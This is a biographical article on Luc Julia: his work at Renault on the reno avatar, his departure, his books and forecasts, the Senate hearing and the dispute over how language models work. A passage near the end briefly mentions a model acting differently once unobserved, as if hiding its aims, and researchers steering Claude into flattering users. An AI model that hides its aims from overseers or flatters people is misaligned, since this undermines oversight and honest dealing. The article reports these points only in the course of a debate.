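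Data was also scarce. European privacy law limited what Renault could collect from customers' cars, and for a long time the company couldn't get the raw images from its own front-facing cameras, because the supplier regarded them as its property. Julia's teams made up for some of this with synthetic data, or simulated sensor readings. They could test a car's systems against many more crashes than Renault could afford to stage, and against events too rare to wait for, such as a kangaroo jumping into the road.

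Julia also worked on the Software République, a partnership through which Renault and other large companies develop projects that none of them would take on alone. Maddyness lists the founding members as Renault, Dassault Systèmes, Thales, Orange, Eviden and STMicroelectronics. For each project, two or three of them team up with start-ups and universities. Julia mentioned one result, a car with a charging station that can also run in reverse, so that the car's battery powers the house. In 2021 Renault assigned him to deal with these partners. He later held the title of senior vice-president for the partnership, and Maddyness describes him as in charge of it.

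### The reno avatar

Julia's most visible work at Renault is reno, an animated character on the dashboard screen that drivers can talk to. It first appeared in the electric Renault 5 in September 2024, and Renault planned to add it to the electric Renault 4 in 2025.

Julia told Capgemini that large language models power reno "completely", but his next remarks and the supplier's description suggest a more mixed design. According to the supplier, Cerence (2024), an American company that makes voice software for cars, the version of reno announced in October 2024 is built on a conventional voice assistant, Cerence Assistant, which controls the car's functions. A second component answers common questions about the car using Renault's own information. A third, Cerence Chat Pro, handles open conversation using several sources, including ChatGPT. A speech program then reads the answer aloud in a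 voice that can sound cheerful, sad or worried.

When a driver asks reno to schedule overnight charging or warm up the car before a journey, the car's own systems can carry out the command. A driver who asks what a warning light means should get an answer from Renault. Only a question about something like the history of the next town needs the language model, which according to Renault is ChatGPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model from OpenAI. Julia told Capgemini that the assistant can use an LLM or its internal system "as required". This design is sensible because a language model can invent a plausible answer, which matters much less in small talk than in advice about the brakes.

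Reno can also speak first, using data from the car's sensors. It might suggest turning on the defroster, or switching from sport to eco mode on a quiet road, and the driver only has to say yes or no. In Renault Group's *The "augmented car", or how AI is redefining mobility*, Julia said this "proactive nature" interested him most. The company says there that reno learns a driver's habits and improves over time, but gives no measurements of how well it does so or how often drivers accept its suggestions.

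Julia probably helped shape the idea for Renault's avatar, reno, and he says the work began before ChatGPT became popular. Cerence supplied much of the technology after working with Renault on it for several years, and OpenAI supplied the language model. Renault's *discover reno* nevertheless refers to "the person who designed it", as if the avatar had a single inventor. Julia's biography for Infoshare, a Polish technology conference, goes further and calls reno the "world-first LLM based Avatar in consumer cars". Cerence's announcement doesn't claim a world first, although the company would have had good reason to advertise one.

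Julia was already considering a different design for later cars. He told Capgemini that a car can't carry enough computing power to run a giant model, but it could run several small agents. One might monitor the lane markings and another the driver's alertness, while an "orchestrator" combined their findings and decided what to do. The industry now calls this agentic AI, and most of it resembles what he described in his SRI papers.

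### Leaving Renault

De Meo left Renault for the luxury group Kering in July 2025. Mestayer and Robert (2025) reported in *Luca de Meo de Renault à Kering* that the chairman had been pushing him to leave over deep disagreements about his management. An interim chief ran Renault for a few days before François Provost took over on 31 July. Renault Group (2025) presented Provost as a company man with 23 years' service, most recently in charge of procurement, partnerships and public affairs.

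Julia left around December 2025, about four months later. The main source is *Comment François Provost efface l'héritage IA de Luc Julia chez Renault* (2026), from La Lettre, a French business and politics news service. It reports that Provost didn't share de Meo's affinity for Julia, that Julia left amid disagreement, and that ten months later Renault had removed the post of chief scientific officer from its organisation chart.

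Neither Julia nor Renault seems to have given a public account of the departure, so the disagreement rests on La Lettre's reporting. There is some independent support for the departure itself, since by May 2026 Infoshare was describing his Renault job in the past tense. La Lettre's account is also plausible, because de Meo had hired Julia to change the company's culture in a role with few fixed duties, and a job like that depends heavily on the chief executive who created it. Provost may simply have wanted each department to look after its own technology, and none of this shows that he thought Julia's work was bad.

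On 15 June 2026 Renault began offering Gemini, Google's AI model, in cars with its openR link screen, including the Renault 4 and 5. This does not appear to be part of the "erasing" of Julia's AI legacy that La Lettre's headline attributes to Provost. Gemini replaced Google Assistant, as Olcina (2026) explained in *Renault remplace Google Assistant par Gemini*, and reno was a separate feature. Renault's *openR link* lists the two side by side. Drivers have to choose Gemini and can go back to Google Assistant at any time, according to Renault's *Îmbunătățirea experienței din mașină cu Gemini, asistentul AI de la Google* (2026). Neither Olcina nor Renault mentioned reno when describing the change.

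The announcements therefore do not suggest that Gemini replaced the reno avatar, though drivers who have both may have little reason to keep using reno. Gemini can hold a conversation, adjust the heating and plan a route around the charge left in the battery, and Renault had advertised reno for most of these functions.

### After Renault

Julia now appears to work for himself, at least partly as a speaker. Infoshare listed his affiliation as "Self" when he gave a talk there on 20 May 2026 about the myths and reality of generative AI.

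SpeakOut also calls him a co-founder of ODIA. There is a company of that name in Toulouse, his home town. Toulouse Team – Invest's *Toulouse, fertile ground for artificial intelligence technologies* describes Odia as a developer of software that sorts and analyses text, founded in April 2020 and established in the city since October 2021, but doesn't name any founders. The shared name and city make a connection quite likely but not certain. If this is the right company, he would have co-founded it while still at Samsung. SpeakOut's page isn't a reliable guide to his present work, as it still has him at Renault "today".

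While he was at Renault, he had another start-up in mind as his next project. He told Maddyness that its technology would replace cookies, the small files that websites use to track visitors, and let people earn money by watching advertisements. This seems quite different from Odia's text analysis, and it is unclear whether he ever launched the company.

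## Books, honours and public reputation

Julia wrote *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* with Ondine Khayat while he was at Samsung. Éditions First published it in January 2019, and ActuIA described it as a response to common falsehoods about AI. The speakers' agency London Speaker Bureau Asia calls it a bestseller but gives no sales figure.

Julia then published two more books. *On va droit dans le mur ?* ("Are we heading straight into a wall?", First, 2022) is about technology and the environment. In *IA génératives, pas créatives* ("Generative AIs, not creative ones", Le Cherche midi, 2025), he returned to his first subject, this time taking ChatGPT into account. In the subtitle, he maintains that artificial intelligence "still" doesn't exist.

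### What Julia means by "doesn't exist"

*Luc Julia : "L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas et la voiture autonome n'existera jamais"* (Colombain, 2019), from the French public radio station franceinfo, recounts Julia's historical argument that computer scientists needed money in 1956, so John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky presented their work as artificial intelligence to win support.

That is roughly right. McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues used the term in an August 1955 proposal asking the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a workshop at Dartmouth College the following summer. McCarthy later said that he had also wanted to keep his distance from cybernetics, a neighbouring field. But the proposal also contained a scientific conjecture, that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. In any case, the origin of a name doesn't settle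 whether the thing exists. Atoms exist, for example, even though their name comes from the Greek for "indivisible" and physicists have split them.

Julia doesn't really deny that the technology exists either. He told ActuIA that he wanted to separate "Hollywood's" artificial intelligence from the real kind, which he prefers to call "augmented intelligence". The Hollywood kind is presumably a machine with its own mind and purposes, and the real kind a tool that helps a person do something better.

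Julia sometimes uses the term "AI" himself. In an interview about electric cars with the magazine Politique Internationale, he described AI as the result of about seventy years of evolution, though he granted that generative AI could feel like a revolution at a century-old carmaker. He said manufacturers had been doing "a bit of AI without knowing it", for example with factory robots and predictive maintenance (spotting wear in a machine before it breaks down). His job title at Ampere also included "AI". If the title of his 2019 book only means that the AI in films doesn't exist, hardly any researcher would have disagreed with it at the time.

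Julia also makes the stronger claim that today's systems are mathematical tools and that mathematics will never produce a general AI, meaning one that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks a person can. In its summary of the book, the Institute of Art and Ideas, a British organisation that runs public debates, says Julia argues that AI "cannot truly think for itself".

The weak step in Julia's argument is going from "it is mathematics" to "it can't be general". Everything a computer does is mathematics in this sense, and physiologists describe nerve cells with equations too. To rule out general AI, Julia would have to identify something thinking requires that computation can't supply. Philosophers have suggested candidates, such as a living body or conscious experience, but they disagree about all of them.

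These systems have also kept gaining abilities. By late 2026, language models were writing much of the software at the companies that build them and had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Julia can still reply that none of this is thinking, but his prediction that general AI will never come looks much riskier than it did in 2019.

### His forecasts

Julia's best-known forecast, which appears in Colombain's headline, is that the self-driving car will never exist. Whether he was wrong depends on what counts as a self-driving car. Engineers grade automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 4 car drives itself and never needs a human to take over, but only in places and conditions its operator has chosen. A Level 5 car could drive itself anywhere a human could drive.

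Taken at face value, Julia's forecast about self-driving cars has failed. Alphabet said in April 2025 that its Waymo taxis were giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week in American cities, with nobody at the wheel. A passenger would reasonably call these self-driving cars, though they are Level 4. The forecast still holds if Julia meant Level 5 cars, which nobody sells.

In May 2024, while Julia worked there, Renault announced plans for driverless minibuses with the Chinese company WeRide, but said that in private cars it would concentrate on helping the driver. Julia's own projects also focused on helping the driver. Renault Group called his approach the "augmented car", with AI as a "co-pilot", which is close to the "augmented intelligence" of his book.

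On a podcast with the recruiter Isabelle Rouhan, Julia also forecast that 85% of existing occupations would disappear by 2035. The forecast became the headline of INfluencia's *« en 2035, 85% des métiers d'aujourd'hui n'existeront plus », Luc Julia, Renault* (2021). If the losses came evenly, about 30% of the occupations of 2021 would have disappeared by the end of 2026, but nothing like that has happened. Julia may have expected most of the losses to come late, or he may have meant only that the work would change a great deal.

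The number resembles a much-repeated claim from a 2017 report by Dell Technologies and the Institute for the Future that 85% of the jobs of 2030 had not been invented yet. Experts at a workshop estimated that figure rather than calculating it. Julia's forecast is hard to reconcile with his view of AI as a tool that augments people, unless he expected other technologies to cause most of the damage. So far he seems to have underestimated self-driving cars and overestimated how much the job market would change.

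He was blunter about the big AI companies. Delano's *There's no point in developing these big 'things' like OpenAI* (2025) took its title from an interview he gave before a conference in Luxembourg. A small model is cheaper and faster for a narrow job, and a carmaker doesn't need a general-purpose one, but "no point" overstates the case. In February 2025, the month of the interview, OpenAI said that 400 million people were using ChatGPT every week. Renault's own reno used a small OpenAI model, and companies often use large models to help train small ones, so the cheaper tools Julia preferred depend partly on the large models he dismissed.

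### Honours and the Senate hearing

According to his biographies, by 2025 Julia had received the Légion d'honneur and the Ordre national du Mérite, France's two main national orders, and was a member of the Académie des technologies, which advises on technology and society.

The French engineers' federation, IESF, also named him one of five finalists for its Prix Marius Lavet, a prize for engineer-inventors. The other finalists included Éric Carreel, who founded the connected-health company Withings, and two physicists, Julie Grollier, who works on brain-inspired computing, and Pascale Senellart, who co-founded the quantum computing company Quandela. The federation introduced Julia first as "Cocréateur de Siri" (co-creator of Siri).

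These honours show that engineers and officials thought highly of him. They are weak evidence about who built Siri, because a jury or a ministry usually works from a summary of the candidate's career and has little reason to check it against old patents.

The Senate used a similar description. Its economic affairs committee, chaired by Dominique Estrosi Sassone, invited Julia to a hearing at 9.30 on Wednesday 18 June 2025. Sénat's *Convocation* (2025), the notice sent to committee members a week earlier, introduced him as "concepteur de l'assistant vocal Siri" (designer of the voice assistant Siri) and a specialist in artificial intelligence, and gave his post at Renault. His hearing was the only item on the agenda apart from "other business".

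"Concepteur" gives Julia more credit than "co-creator" because it leaves out everyone else. Even if he fully deserved the Siri title, it would have been an odd qualification for explaining AI in 2025. In the 1990s, Julia and his colleagues at SRI worked largely with hand-designed components, such as rules for combining speech with pen strokes, whereas large language models (LLMs) learn from examples. His work at Renault was more relevant because he had overseen AI research there and worked on a product that used an LLM.

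### The video and the argument about language models

The Senate streamed the hearing live and put the recording online. In a video, a critic went through the testimony sentence by sentence and criticized it in detail. The critic was probably Thibaut Giraud, a philosopher with a large YouTube audience under the name Monsieur Phi. Critics accused Julia of inventing parts of his CV and of misdescribing how language models work. The newspaper *Libération* reportedly found the criticism partly exaggerated.

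It is too strong to accuse Julia of "inventing" his Siri credit, given his patents, his papers with Adam Cheyer and his months as a director at Apple. His best defence is that in 2020, before the dispute, he told Welcome to the Jungle that he wasn't part of the company that created the app. Someone protecting an invented story wouldn't normally say that. It doesn't excuse the inflated versions of the credit that appeared under his name for years, often on pages promoting him as a speaker.

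Giraud set out his side of the dispute over language models at length in his book *La Parole aux machines* (Grasset, 2025). According to Anselin's review, *Robots parleurs* (May 2026), the book's two main targets are Julia's 2019 book and one by the philosopher Raphaël Enthoven.

Both sides can agree that engineers train an LLM by giving it a huge amount of text and having it predict the next token, a word or part of a word. After each attempt, the training program adjusts the strength of the connections in the network to make the next prediction slightly better. Nobody writes in the rules of grammar or the facts of geography. Critics have therefore called LLMs "stochastic parrots", programs that repeat fragments of what they have read with some randomness.

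Giraud accepts the description of the training but thinks the parrot comparison misses what the training produces. His best example is a model that researchers trained only on written records of chess games. They found artificial neurons in it whose activity depended on whether a particular square was occupied. To test whether this was a coincidence, they set those neurons to the values they would have had if the square were empty. The model then chose its next moves as if the piece were gone.

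This is good evidence that the model had built something like an internal board and was using it to choose moves. Anselin also describes work by Anthropic in which researchers changed particular values inside its model Claude. One change made Claude flatter the person it was talking to, and another made it bring up the Golden Gate Bridge repeatedly. A program that only stitched together remembered phrases would be unlikely to have such controls.

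The experiments are evidence against the view that predicting words rules out representing the world. They don't prove that a model thinks for itself in the sense Julia cares about, since representing a board is much less than intending to win. Chess is also a small, orderly domain, and the chess model still made some mistakes.

Another of Giraud's points is a more direct objection to Julia's "never". Nobody programs an LLM's abilities one by one, so nobody has a complete list of them. A model may fail a task with one instruction and manage it with another, and because the number of possible instructions is practically endless, it is close to impossible to show that a model can't do something. Some predictions about the future of AI may still be worth making, but anyone who says that a whole class of machines will never do something needs a very good argument from principle.

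Giraud also complains about what philosophers call motte and bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and, when challenged, defends a modest one that nobody disputes. Anselin directs this criticism at some defenders of human uniqueness, without naming Julia. It does fit his book, which is called "Artificial intelligence does not exist" although he explains that he means the Hollywood kind. In his favour, Julia drew this distinction himself when the book came out, well before anyone forced him to.

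Julia could find some support in Anselin's reservations about Giraud. Giraud describes LLMs as simulators that respond to input without any intention of their own, but he also credits them with degrees of autonomy, including over values. Anselin thinks these two descriptions are in tension. When a model behaves differently because it is no longer under observation, we could say that it was hiding its aims, or that a complicated statistical system gave an unexpected result in new conditions. The second description is close to Julia's view of AI as a tool, although Anselin points out that the practical danger may be the same.

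Anselin also cites the philosopher Éloïse Boisseau, who warns that people tend to credit the machine with intelligence that really comes from what they do with its output. Michel Bitbol, another philosopher he mentions, holds that thinking depends on being a living creature with a body. If Bitbol is right, Julia's conclusion about thinking may be correct even though "it is only mathematics" is a poor argument for it.

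Both men could therefore be partly right. Julia's claim that these systems have no will of their own is still open to serious debate. But as an explanation of how an LLM works, "a mathematical tool" leaves out how much structure a model can learn from text alone, which is the most surprising thing researchers have found.

### After the dispute

The dispute didn't end Julia's public career, though he may have received fewer invitations than before. In March 2025, three months before the hearing, he was one of the main speakers at the Journée de l'Economie at the Luxembourg Chamber of Commerce. He spoke at Infoshare in May 2026, after leaving Renault.

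He was still giving interviews in November 2026. AgoraVox's *Dr Luc Julia : "Elon Musk ment depuis 2014"* (2026) presents a video in which Jean Robin interviews him about AI. The quotation in the title means "Elon Musk has been lying since 2014" and probably refers to self-driving cars, which Musk has been promising since around then. Robin introduced Julia as a recognised expert with a CV "long comme le bras" (as long as your arm). AgoraVox accepts contributions from the public, so an appearance there is a lesser sign of recognition than an invitation from the Senate.
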